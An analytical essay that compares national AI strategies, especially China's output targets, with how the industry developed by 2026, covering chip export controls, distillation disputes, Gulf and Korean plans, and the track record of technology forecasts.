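TechNode's *China holds 15% of global AI firms* (2025) breaks down CAICT's total for 2024. Applications brought in 566.5 billion yuan, and AI-equipped phones, computers and connected cars drove their growth. Infrastructure brought in 309.9 billion. Models and the software frameworks for building them brought in 31.5 billion yuan, or about $4.3 billion, compared with about $3.7 billion for OpenAI alone that year.

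Much of this might have counted as related industry when the State Council set its targets. Ding called the line between core and related industries "fuzzy", and noted that some government plans put smart vehicles, wearable devices and robots outside the core. If statisticians count a phone as an AI product once it has an assistant, the industry's measured size can grow even if phone sales don't.

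Zhu, Geng and He (2026) write in *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* that no definition of AI is universally accepted. One of the three works for a research institute of China's statistics bureau. They propose a core AI industry that includes chip making, basic software, drones, industrial robots, and digital content such as e-books, music, films and games. To find AI companies in other industries, they search business descriptions for 110 keywords, including "computer", "database" and "blockchain", and ask government departments to confirm the matches. In one region where they tried the method, the AI industry's revenue grew by 11.6 percent in 2024, about half CAICT's national rate, and its profits fell.

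A total based on revenue also counts some work twice. If a company sells a chip for 100 yuan to a server maker, which sells the finished server for 150, their combined revenue is 250 yuan, but the server is worth only 150.

The industry would have met its 2025 target under all but the strictest of these objections. CAICT's total for 2024, excluding all applications, was about 341 billion yuan, so it needed to grow by about 17 percent to reach 400 billion in 2025. Infrastructure had grown by 54 percent the year before. Starting from the vice minister's narrow count of 51 billion in 2019, the industry would have needed to grow by 41 percent a year to reach 400 billion. CAICT's broader count grew by about 29 percent a year over that period, and at that rate the narrow count would have reached only about 230 billion. Meeting the 2020 target did depend on the change of definition, since no narrow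 count came close to it.

The planners also wanted AI to be the "main driving force" of China's industrial upgrading and economic transformation by 2025. That year the core industry's revenue equalled about 0.9 percent of GDP, and its real contribution was smaller because of the double counting. Rhodium Group's *China's "New" Strategic Industries Will Not Produce 5% Growth* (2026) argues that AI, robotics, batteries, solar power, power construction and electric vehicles combined will not produce 5 percent growth. Nvidia alone had more revenue in its latest financial year ($216 billion) than China's whole core AI industry had in 2025 (about $174 billion).

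### The 2019 scorecard

Western analysts also tried to measure who led in AI. Castro and colleagues divided 100 points among the United States, China and the European Union in six categories. Where they had comparable numbers, they gave each region points in proportion to its share of the three regions' total. China had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, the United States 116 and the European Union 92, so an indicator worth two points would give them about 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4.

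| Category | Points available | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 15 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Research | 15 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Companies and investment | 25 | 14.9 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Adoption | 10 | 1.0 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Data | 25 | 8.1 | 11.6 | 5.4 |
| Hardware | 10 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 100 | 44.2 | 32.3 | 23.5 |
| Total with data worth 10 and hardware 25 | 100 | 48.3 | 29.1 | 22.5 |

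The last row swaps the weights of data and hardware because hardware turned out to be scarcer. China's score for data falls from 11.6 points to 4.6, and its score for hardware rises from 2.5 to 6.3. The ranking does not change, but the American lead over China grows from 12 points to 19.

China placed second because of its scores for adoption and data. In the other four categories combined, it scored 13.0 points, against 16.8 for the European Union. Its adoption score came from a survey in which 32 percent of Chinese firms said they were using AI, compared with 22 percent in the United States. Its data score came from eight indicators, such as mobile payments, broadband subscriptions and the output of connected devices. None of them measured written text, the kind of data foundation models needed most.

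Even the hardware category partly measured the wrong thing. Two of its five indicators came from the list of the 500 fastest supercomputers, which ranks machines by how quickly they solve large systems of equations using high-precision numbers. Only 133 of them used accelerators, nearly all made by Nvidia or Intel. When Castro and colleagues updated the scorecard in January 2021, China had nearly twice as many machines on the list as the United States, but the overall American lead had grown slightly, to 44.6 points against 32.0, mainly because American start-ups attracted much more investment.

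Ding had built a similar index a year before the scorecard, with a similar result of 33 points for the United States and 17 for China. He found that data would need more than four times the weight of each of his other three factors (hardware, research and the commercial environment) for the two countries to draw level. This should have made readers doubt that data could put China ahead.

### The position in 2026

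The gap between the United States and China depends greatly on the measure. According to Stanford HAI, American organisations produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organisations produced 30, up from 40 and 15 in 2024. South Korea produced 5, while France, Britain and Canada produced 1 each despite their investments in research.

The best public models are closer still. In March 2026 the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 percent on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The percentage means little, because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary, but a gap in ratings can be converted into a chance of winning:

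chance that voters prefer the stronger model = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the difference between the two ratings. With ratings near 1,500, a lead of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, so voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. That is a small advantage in everyday conversation, but it is weak evidence about long programming or research tasks, which Arena's voters rarely test. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind. The true gap is probably larger, since Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than the ones they sell.

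Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, or about 4 percent as much, according to Stanford HAI. Chinese companies had raised about 80 percent as much as American ones in 2017 and 2018, and about 40 percent as much in 2019, according to Castro and colleagues. These figures leave out Chinese state funds and most of what large companies spend out of their own profits. Beraja, Yang, Yuchtman and a co-author estimated that government funds invested about $184 billion in Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023, which is still less than American companies raised privately in 2025 alone.

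China also has much less computing power. China Daily (2026) reported that the industry ministry put the country's AI capacity at 1,590 exaflop/s (billion billion calculations a second) in 2025. Chinese statistics usually count this in 16-bit arithmetic, in which one Nvidia H100 reaches about a thousandth of an exaflop/s. That would equal about 1.6 million H100s, or roughly 9 percent of the world total that Stanford HAI gives. The estimate is rough, because the Chinese figure may include older chips that are poorly suited to large models and leaves out computers that Chinese firms rent abroad.

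The gap is even wider between large sites. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

Lee's two years ended in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3 and American start-ups were raising far more money than Chinese ones. His book had been more careful. It divided commercial AI into four kinds and gave odds for about 2023. Lee expected China to lead in internet services (60–40) and in systems that see and hear (80–20), the two countries to be level in self-driving machines, and the United States to lead in software for businesses (70–30). Several of these odds look sensible. For example, Baidu and the American company Waymo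 each passed 250,000 driverless taxi rides a week during 2025. But none of the four kinds was a general language model, which soon became the main area of competition.

### Export controls

On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The rule for chips relied on a simple score:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

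An exporter needed a licence if a chip scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 could perform 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scored 624 × 8, or 4,992. By the same formula, the chip that China's industry ministry had wanted by 2020 would have scored 2,048.

The rule allowed Nvidia to sell the H800, a fast chip with a slower connection, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. In October 2023 the government dropped the condition about connections, which brought the H800 under the ban. American policy has been less consistent since then. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but it reversed the decision in July. That December the president said that Nvidia could sell its much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government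 received a quarter of the revenue.

By 2019, Castro and colleagues had warned that countries with weak chip industries were vulnerable to other governments. They described how ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, nearly collapsed in 2018 when the United States cut off its supply of American parts, and how the Commerce Department had since blacklisted Huawei. They wrote that computing power "used to be a commodity China could easily procure". Yet they gave hardware only a tenth of the points. In February 2019, President Trump ordered officials to protect the American lead in AI from foreign rivals, but his order did not mention chip exports.

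The effect of the controls is hard to measure. Nvidia used to earn 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue in China. If Chinese companies had kept buying at that rate, the country might now have about a fifth of the world's AI computing power, twice its estimated share. But the American spending boom after 2022 would probably have reduced China's share even without the controls. Some chips also get past the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate in December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. Chinese companies have also found substitutes. DeepSeek said the same month that Huawei's newest chips were handling a substantial part of the traffic for one of its models.

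Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem, and that money never had been. Such controls hurt more as models improve and attract more users, because every answer requires computing power. Chinese developers have still trained good models, but the controls limit how many customers they can serve and how many experiments they can run.

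### Open models and distillation

Chinese developers have partly avoided the chip shortage by giving their models away. When a company publishes an open-weight model, its users supply the chips to run it. Users can also keep their data off Chinese servers, which matters to many foreign businesses. Li Lecheng said in March 2026 that China had ranked first in the world in downloads of open-source models over the previous year. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found a narrow Chinese lead in 2025, with about 17 percent of downloads to 16 percent for American developers.

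The 2017 planners made openness one of their four basic principles, but they were thinking of tools for building AI. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the industry ministry's three-year action plan shows that by 2020 officials wanted open-source platforms that could train models across many machines, and eight kinds of product, including drones, service robots, translation systems and smart home devices. Facial recognition systems were to detect more than 97 percent of faces in difficult scenes, and smart televisions were to take more than 90 percent of the market. The plan's list did not include a general model that could do several of these jobs.

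American companies argue that Chinese developers owe part of their progress to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers and worked solutions to large numbers of questions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale".

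Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing products. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks that July as a standard technique, and that an unnamed American official said the US government considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

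Distillation seems to help, but it cannot replace a developer's own training. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the text Meta used to train Llama 3. A developer still has to train a capable model on ordinary text before these exchanges are of much use. They are then far more useful per token than web pages, because they show a model how to reason through difficult tasks. The American official's view would gain support if Chinese models fell further behind after American companies blocked the accounts. If the gap stayed the same, Chinese researchers would deserve more of the credit.

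### Taiwan, South Korea and the Gulf

The contest between the United States and China depends on a few smaller places that the 2019 scorecard left out. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip. In January 2018, Taiwan's government announced an AI action plan with about NT$36 billion ($1.2 billion) over four years, part of which paid for chip research. Officials saw that Taiwan's strength in semiconductors would matter, but the chip programme concentrated on small processors for devices such as cameras and cars. Most of the growth came from chips for data centres, and TSMC invested about $41 billion in 2025, far more than the government's plan.

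South Korea had the most accurate strategy on this point. In December 2019 its government set out to become the world leader in AI chips by 2030, building on the country's position in memory. It hoped to do this with a new kind of chip that does calculations inside the memory. So far, high-bandwidth memory has been far more successful, and the Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's supply. South Korea ranks third in notable AI models, well behind the United States and China.

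The Gulf states became important because they have cheap energy, money to invest and good relations with Washington. In October 2017 the United Arab Emirates published an AI strategy and appointed what it called the world's first minister for AI. The strategy concentrated on using AI in public services, transport, health and other areas, and the country now has one of the highest rates of AI use in the world. The strategy did not predict that the Emirates would host other countries' computers. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and several American partners, including OpenAI, announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company founded in 2024, has bought stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Saudi Arabia published its strategy only in 2020 and launched its own AI company, Humain, in 2025.

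These plans also depend on American permission to import chips. In 2023 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips sent to much of the Middle East, partly because officials feared that the chips would end up in China. In November 2025 it approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to each of G42 and Humain. A government writing a strategy in 2018 could hardly have planned for these controls, but it could have considered where its chips would come from.

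### Did China's plan succeed?

The case that China's strategy succeeded rests on its industry's output and on the number and use of its models. By the official count, China's core AI industry passed its 2030 target in 2025, and the country had 6,600 AI companies by mid-2026. Chinese developers produce more notable models than those of any other country except the United States, and people around the world download their open-weight models. China also leads in AI papers and in installing industrial robots.

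The case that the plan failed rests on chips, investment and computing capacity. In December 2026, Wei Wei, a senior official at the industry ministry, said it would keep pushing for breakthroughs in "high-end chips and underlying algorithms", according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). The planners had admitted to gaps in both more than nine years earlier. Wei also said that more than 30 percent of major manufacturers used AI, the same threshold Li had reported for the end of 2025. Output passed its target mainly because Chinese companies sell huge numbers of devices with AI in them, which takes skill but does not make a country the centre of the field.

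It is also unclear how much of China's success is due to the plan. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *As China's Government Mobilizes for AI Leadership*, noted that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, called the plan a long wish list with little explanation of how to achieve it. They expected Chinese companies to be among the world leaders in several applications by 2030, but doubted that a government plan would be the deciding factor. The rise of DeepSeek, which no ministry had chosen as a champion, supports that doubt. The plan probably did more by encouraging local governments to buy AI systems, as police forces did with facial recognition, and by expanding AI courses at universities.

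### Verdict

China's output target for 2020 was *wrong* by the definition officials used when they set it. The target for 2025 is *right*, even if phones and cars are excluded, unless statisticians return to the narrowest definition. The expectation that China would lead in some technologies by 2025 is also *right*, because of facial recognition and open-weight models, but the expectation that AI would be the main force behind its economic transformation by then was *wrong*. The goal of world leadership by 2030 is *not yet due*, and China is unlikely to achieve it unless its companies can make or buy many more advanced chips.

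Lee's forecast that China could be ahead within two years was *wrong*. The order in the 2019 scorecard was *right for the wrong reason*, since China ranked second because of its data and adoption but has kept that place through its language models. South Korea was *wrong* to expect to catch up by 2022 but *right* that its memory industry would make it important to AI.

A naive forecast would have correctly ranked the United States first and China second. It would not have predicted that China could build models only months behind the best American ones with about a tenth of the world's computing power, or that the American government would decide how many chips China could buy.

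## Whether the errors could have been avoided

Most governments misjudged which input would be scarce, and few planned for another government limiting their access to chips. Whether they deserve blame depends on what they could have known at the time. One defence is that large language models were a break whose timing nobody could have predicted. Critics can answer that the evidence was public by the end of 2018 and that officials overlooked it. Some scholars would say that both sides misread the strategies, because governments write them to rally support and attract investment, which a strategy can do without being accurate.

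### A break that nobody could have dated

In 2018 the best language models still looked like narrow AI. OpenAI trained its first GPT model, released that June, on about 7,000 unpublished books. It beat earlier systems on nine of the twelve language tasks OpenAI tried, but only after researchers trained it further on labelled examples for each task. Google's BERT, released in October, also needed this further training. An adviser who followed this work could reasonably have concluded that developers would need fewer labelled examples than before, and that banks and hospitals would still hold the data that mattered.

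GPT-2, released in February 2019, could attempt some tasks without such examples but did many of them badly. OpenAI found that GPT-2's summaries of news articles were only slightly better than three sentences picked at random from the article. In May 2020, GPT-3 showed how much a larger model could improve on this. By then, at least 28 governments had published strategies. Google, which knew more about language models than any ministry did, was also slow.

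This defence is weaker for what AI can do than for how the industry is organised. In a 2016 survey, published in May 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach various milestones. The median forecasts were 2024 for translating languages and 2026 for writing a high-school essay. ChatGPT could write such essays by the end of 2022, so the essay forecast was about four years too late. The researchers were not asked whether one model would do both jobs and hundreds of others, or whether it would cost tens of millions of dollars to train. They did not know this themselves, so officials could hardly have learned it from them.

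However, surprise can only excuse plans written before GPT-3 appeared. *Strategic AI Governance* (Tjondronegoro, 2024) compared the latest strategy documents of 14 leading countries, dated from 2017 to 2021, and found that all the countries treated data as equally important as AI itself. Seven of the documents came out after GPT-3, including those of Germany, Britain, India and Australia. This is only partial evidence, since a government can stress data and also buy chips, and OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021. But a lack of warning can't fully explain plans written a year or more after the model appeared.

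### What was public at the end of 2018

The critics' case rests on a series of public events, most of which took place within two years.

| Date | Event | What a careful reader could infer |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The United States refuses Intel permission to supply chips for Chinese supercomputers | One government can limit another's computing power |
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer | Language models can use many chips at once |
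| December 2017 | Baidu researchers publish tests of how errors fall as training data grows | Larger training runs bring predictable gains |
| April 2018 | The United States cuts off ZTE's supply of American parts | Export bans can cripple a large company |
| May 2018 | OpenAI publishes its analysis of training runs | Leading developers are buying far more computing |
| June and October 2018 | OpenAI and Google release GPT and BERT | One model trained on plain text helps with many tasks |
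| November 2018 | The US Commerce Department asks for comments on new export controls and lists AI chips as a candidate | Controls on AI chips are under discussion |

The Baidu result is the most striking, because it came two years before OpenAI's scaling laws. Joel Hestness and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of data for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four, the error fell along a smooth curve that they could extend to larger datasets. China's science ministry had chosen Baidu as a national champion only weeks before. If the ministry had asked Baidu's researchers what they were finding, it might have learned that developers were becoming able to make progress by spending more money.

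By December 2018, a careful reader could have known that the largest training runs were growing fast, that size brought predictable improvement, and that governments could block chip sales. They could not have known when a language model would become a popular product, which company would sell it, or whether the growth would last. The strategies should still have considered that computing might become scarce, even though it was reasonable to be unsure whether it would.

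An unsure government can still insure itself. A public computer is worth buying when

p × L > cost

where p is the chance of a shortage and L is the loss if one comes. Suppose that a government plans to spend €1.5 billion on AI, as France did, and thinks a shortage would waste a third of it, or €500 million. France's last expansion of Jean Zay cost about €45 million. At that price the purchase pays off if the chance of a shortage is above 9 percent. The sum flatters the purchase a little, since one machine would not prevent the whole loss and chips become outdated within a few years. Even so, an official who doubted that computing would matter much had a good reason to buy some.

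Few governments changed course quickly. South Korea did so in December 2019 with its plan to lead the world in AI chips. The American order of February 2019 directed agencies to favour AI projects when allocating time on their high-performance computers, and in June 2021 the government appointed a task force to plan a shared national computer for AI researchers. In March 2021 a commission set up by Congress urged tighter controls on the machines that make advanced chips, and the government imposed such controls in October 2022. In its strategy of September 2021, Britain promised only to evaluate the country's computing needs. An independent review followed in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT.

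The governments that acted first were already watching the chip market because they had a chip industry or a military rivalry. The evidence was public, but a ministry of science or education had little reason to look for it in export notices.

### Strategies that were never meant as forecasts

Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, studied the strategy documents of China, the United States, France and Germany, which they called a "hybrid of policy and discourse", and found much the same story in all four. Leaders present AI as a historic upheaval, or as the next in a line of great inventions, so its arrival seems inevitable. They describe a race between nations, as when Germany's high-tech strategy warned that "the fast beat the slow", so joining in seems necessary. They stress that the outcome is uncertain, which creates a need for leadership. Finally, they commit money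 and set up institutions, which make the chosen path hard to leave.

Bareis and Katzenbach point out a contradiction in the strategies, which present AI as unstoppable but also as something leaders can steer. Consistency matters less if the purpose is to win support. On this view, China's planners were asking local officials and companies to act when they announced that their country would lead in AI by 2030, and it would be a mistake to judge the statement as a prediction.

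*What explains governments interest in artificial intelligence?* (Fatima, Desouza and colleagues, 2021) gives a related account, drawn from economics. It treats the plans as signals from a government that knows its own intentions to an audience that doesn't, such as citizens, other states and research centres. Some signals are honest and deliberate, some are deliberate and false, and others reveal more than the sender intended. Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries* compares such signals to those of a used-car dealer who praises a car but refuses to give a warranty on it. A plan that promises world leadership without a budget is much like that dealer's offer.

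Many plans fit this description. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, reviewed 34 of them in 2020 and concluded in *How different countries view artificial intelligence* that most were "far more aspirational than practical". According to Global Government Forum's *National AI strategies more “aspirational than practical”, report finds* (2020), most plans did not specify who would carry them out, by when, or how to measure success. The same article reports that none of the plans had a communications strategy, which fits the account less well. That is an odd omission if governments wrote the plans mainly to rally the public, although the audience may have been investors and other governments.

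The signalling account can be tested. If the strategies were advertisements, governments would have described their own strengths as the ones that would decide the competition in AI, and many did. China stressed data, Canada its professors, Germany its machine makers and Britain its universities. South Korea was right about chips, but it also chose an existing strength, so its success may owe more to luck than to better analysis.

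Advertising does not explain the spending, however. Canada and France paid for hundreds of research posts because their governments believed that researchers would bring an industry, and Britain paid for trials of data trusts because its advisers believed that data was the obstacle. Both beliefs were wrong, whatever the documents were for. Advertising best explains the plans that came with no new money, which by Kung's count were most of those published between November 2018 and January 2020.

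Governments corrected themselves slowly, partly because the people appointed to the new institutes and chairs had reason to defend the plan, and ministers did not want to admit a mistake. Bareis and Katzenbach call this "lock-in". The second phase of Canada's strategy, four years after the first, still set aside only about 9 percent of its money for computing.

*AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), an essay collection from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues more harshly that national policies have mainly reinforced the idea that AI deserves government strategies and spending. If so, a strategy could succeed politically even if all its forecasts were wrong.

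### Seven recurring errors

The same errors appear in many countries' strategies. The table gives one example of each, with an assessment of whether a careful reader could have caught it by the end of 2018.

| Error | Case | Could a reader have caught it by the end of 2018? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the current technique forward | Kai-Fu Lee assumed that no successor to the deep learning of the time was coming | Partly. Language models were improving, but nobody could date the break |
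| Giving weight to what had statistics | The 2019 scorecard gave data more points than hardware | Partly. Nobody published good counts of AI chips by country |
| Mistaking a falling price for falling spending | Hall and Pesenti expected cheaper computing to reach more users | Yes, once OpenAI published its figures in May 2018 |
| Favouring inputs a government could supply | Britain promoted data trusts | Yes. Ordnance Survey had told the House of Lords that it lacked processing power |
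| Treating a target as a forecast | Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, presented China's targets as a timetable | Yes. The plan's wording made clear that these were goals |
| Leaving out other states' reactions | China set speed targets for chips that Huawei could meet only with a foreign manufacturer | Yes. The United States had already blocked Intel's sales in 2015 |
| Relying on shared sources | Hall and Pesenti cited four financial and consulting firms on AI's economic value | Yes, by reading the footnotes |

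Schmidt presented a Chinese government target as a forecast. In November 2017 he told a Washington conference, speaking of China, that "by 2030 they will dominate the industries of AI", and added that the Chinese government had said so. The State Council's plan had stated this as a goal, and three months earlier Creemers, Triolo and colleagues had called the plan a wish list. Warnings like Schmidt's helped to persuade American officials that they were in a race, so the mistake had consequences even though the prediction is unlikely to come true.

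It makes sense for a government to concentrate on what it can change. A ministry can create a professorship or publish a data set from its own budget, but chips come from a few foreign companies at market prices. The error is to infer that an input matters because a ministry can supply it. Officials might have avoided this by listing what AI developers lacked and what the state could provide, then checking how far the two lists overlapped.

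The preference for available statistics was harder to avoid. In 2019 an analyst could find figures on mobile payments, broadband and published papers for nearly every country, but estimates of each country's stock of AI chips appeared only later. The analyst could still have given hardware more weight and admitted that the measure was poor.

Five of the seven errors could therefore have been avoided without special insight into technology. The assumption that the current technique would continue was the hardest to avoid, and it probably did the most damage, because the importance the strategies gave to data depended on it.

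### Why agreement was weak evidence

Much of the documents' agreement that AI would transform the economy, which could reassure readers in 2018, came from the same few sources. Digital Watch's *Report outlines recommendations for UK to advance in AI* repeats the best-known figure in Hall and Pesenti's review, that AI could add £630 billion to the British economy by 2035. The growth rates that accompany this figure come from Accenture. The review also cited PwC, McKinsey and Bank of America, and the White House's Council had relied on Accenture a year earlier.

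People also changed the meaning of some numbers when they repeated them. In the foreword to a 2019 report, the head of Microsoft in Britain wrote that the "global AI market" could be worth up to $15.7 trillion by 2030. PwC had given the same figure for the same year, but as an estimate of the gain to world GDP. The AI market is what customers pay AI companies, which is a much smaller sum. Anyone who saw the number in both places might have thought that two organisations had reached it independently.

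Statisticians have a formula for how much such agreement is worth. If n sources make errors of similar size, and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent sources:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Sources count in full when their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but together count as only one when they all make the same mistake (ρ = 1). At a correlation of 0.5, 28 strategies are worth 28 / (1 + 27 × 0.5), or about two independent opinions. At 0.2 they are worth about four. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it was surely well above zero, because governments read the same consultancies and each other's plans.

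The themes of the plans suggest the same thing. Fatima and colleagues found six themes in the 34 plans published by January 2020: public services, industry, data, research, the ethics of algorithms and governance. Computing power is not among them. Dozens of governments gave data its own heading, which shows how common the view was but adds little evidence that it was right.

Borrowing figures was still a reasonable choice for a small ministry without economists who understood AI. Hall and Pesenti could not have checked PwC's method in detail in 2017, because PwC published its full account only in 2018. They could have noticed that PwC and Accenture disagreed about whether China or the United States would gain more, a sign that neither figure was reliable.

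### How often technology forecasts come true

If most technology forecasts fail, governments deserve less criticism for failing too. The best-studied list of such forecasts is from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who named 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts graded each forecast on a five-point scale. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 percent passed, meaning that their average grade was one of the top two. Cheap worldwide communication and business computers did well, and human hibernation did badly. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates, so they were far too confident.

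Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts that looked ahead ten years or more, from documents published by bodies such as the United Nations, NASA and the Club of Rome, and found that 35 percent were right. A forecast counted as right only if its date was off by no more than 30 percent of the time it looked ahead, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was right if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

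*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the highest accuracy, an average score of 0.76 out of 1 for 81 forecasts made in the 1990s about weapons and equipment in 2020. Kott and Perconti removed vague statements, rewrote conditional ones as unconditional, and had ten senior US Army scientists grade the forecasts. The standard was generous, because a technology counted if a qualified prototype existed in any advanced country, even if no army used it.

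Writers who study individual futurists disagree about how accurate they are. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, reports on a study of the non-fiction of three science-fiction authors, which found that Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were right about half the time and Robert Heinlein about 35 percent of the time. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, graded well-known professional futurists and found much lower rates of accuracy.

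| Study | Forecasts | Who judged | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, from 1967 for 2000 | Eight outside experts | About 45% |
| Mullins | 435, mostly from the 1960s to 1990 | Research analysts | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, from the 1990s for 2020 | Ten US Army scientists | 76% |
| Karnofsky | Predictions by three science-fiction writers | Paid researchers | 35% to about 50% |
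| Luu | Predictions by Ray Kurzweil, Michio Kaku and Patrick Dixon | Luu alone | 7%, 3% and 10% |

These rates depend as much on the judge as on the forecaster. Mullins could verify 32 of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts and found 37.5 percent right, below the 45 percent from Albright's panel. The gap is much larger for Kurzweil, with an admirer rating the same list of predictions 86 percent accurate and Luu rating it 7 percent. Futurists also rate themselves generously. The futurist Andy Hines writes on his blog, AndyHinesight, that he and several colleagues were about 67 percent accurate by their own reckoning.

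The accuracy of forecasts also depends on their subject. Albright's panel judged about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication correct, and far fewer in other fields. Albright explains that computers had been getting steadily better and cheaper for years, so a forecaster could extend the trend. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, similarly argues that someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected too much of nearly everything except electronics. Odlyzko, in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, also names computers and mobile phones as exceptions to the rule that forecasts are too optimistic.

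Most of the governments' predictions about AI were about economics rather than computing. Hall and Pesenti correctly predicted that computing would get cheaper, and forecasts of that kind usually succeed. But which firms would lead and how much the economy would gain are economic questions, and Mullins found that only 18 percent of economic forecasts were right, the lowest rate of any subject. Forecasts based on expert opinion were right 16 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for those that extended measured trends. Advisers who relied on expert opinion to answer economic questions were therefore using a method with a poor record on the subject that forecasters have predicted least accurately.

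### Did the AI strategies do worse than usual?

By December 2026, 21 predictions or assumptions by public bodies had fallen due. Nine were right:

- Researchers would stay scarce.
- Companies would open laboratories near good universities.
- Computing would get cheaper.
- AI's users would become more varied.
- Countries could gain from AI without building the leading models.
- Japan's researchers would need a large public AI computer.
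- South Korea's memory industry would make it important to AI.
- China's core AI industry would reach its 2025 output target.
- China would lead in some technologies by 2025.

Another nine predictions were wrong. Two were about inputs: that better access to data would remove Britain's main obstacle, and that computing power would not hold researchers back. Three were about places: that the places that trained researchers would lead the industry, that their manufacturing would make Germany and Europe leaders in industrial AI, and that South Korea would catch up by 2022. The other four were Germany's estimate of €32 billion in extra output, China's output target for 2020, China's choice of champions, and China's hope that AI would drive its economic transformation by 2025.

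France's bet on researchers and the House of Lords committee's warning about a few American companies were both right, but for the wrong reasons. Many specialist suppliers emerged in applications, as expected, but not in chips, cloud computing or models.

That makes 43 percent right, close to the 45 percent of Kahn and Wiener and somewhat above the 35 percent in Mullins's sample. The number is too small for fine comparisons. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a share is

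standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.43 × 0.57 / 21) ≈ 0.11

so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 20 to 65 percent. Several of the successes were also easy. Researchers were already scarce in 2017, companies were already opening laboratories near universities, and computing had been getting cheaper for decades. Without those three, six of 18 predictions were right, or a third.

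The AI strategies had about the same hit rate as technology forecasts usually do, but a hit rate covers only the predictions that forecasters made. The most important developments, including general language models, training runs costing tens of millions of dollars and American limits on China's access to chips, hardly appear in the official plans. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that their study also leaves out technologies nobody predicted, and suggest this may be its most serious limitation. Without a count of omissions in older forecasts, it is unclear whether governments missed more than earlier forecasters did.

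### The problem of hindsight

Once the result is known, it is easy to find people who predicted it. Hwang, Varian, and Amodei and Hernandez look wise now, but other confident predictions in 2018 were wrong. Some commentators expected deep learning to reach its limits soon and funding to collapse, and Ford planned to have a large fleet of driverless taxis on the road by 2021. An official who acted on every plausible prediction would have had to buy chips, prepare for a slump in AI and rewrite the traffic laws at the same time.

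It is hard to blame governments for failing to foresee language models, but their errors of reasoning were much easier to avoid. Economists in 2017 already knew that spending on something can rise while its price falls. Governments could also have distinguished goals from predictions and checked whether two reports cited the same consultancy.

Hindsight can also hide successes, because a forecast that things will stay the same is easy to overlook when it comes true. McKinsey's *Artificial intelligence in the United Kingdom* (2019) stated that no other country came close to the United States and China in putting AI to use, while Britain's government still hoped to make the country a global centre for AI. McKinsey was describing the present. A forecaster who expected the same two countries to stay ahead would have been right about models and investment, but not about the share of people using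 AI.

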